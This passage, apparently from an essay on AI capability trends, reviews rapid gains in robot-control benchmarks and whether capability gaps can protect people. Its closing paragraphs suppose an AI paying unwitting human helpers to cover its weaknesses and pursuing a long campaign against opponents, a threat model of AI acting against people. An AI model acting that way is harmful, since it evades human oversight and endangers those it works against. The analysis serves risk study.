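The weak area is improving quickly, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best systems' score on its index of robot control rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. The ninefold figure makes the gain sound bigger than it is, because the index uses the odds of beating an older robot model. Those odds rose to 104 to 1, which means the win rate went from about 92 per cent to about 99. A plainer measure, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least four times in five, rose from 25 to 43 per cent in the same three months.

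Real robots show a similar change. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports results on 16 tasks that the company XDOF sets for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts.

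These results count against the prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues that specialists would win. According to Playground, general language models now hold the first two places on its index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Specialists may still be cheaper, since Playground also found that the smartest systems cost the most. The results show that a weakness can shrink a great deal within a few months. They don't show that AI closed the gap by itself, as in the example of a system that does its own research, because companies with many human engineers built the new models.

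Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considered whether Anthropic's newest model counts as AGI, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He answered "almost". He found that its gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or made-up facts. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such gaps for protection, because a weakness is easier to use when people can describe it.

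The risk also depends on which gaps remain. An AI that can't do laundry can pay someone who will do it without asking why. A weakness protects people better if hired helpers can't make up for it without understanding the AI's plan. One example is poor judgement about how to sustain a long campaign against determined opponents. Training would also be slow to fix that weakness, because nobody can check such judgement until the campaign is over.
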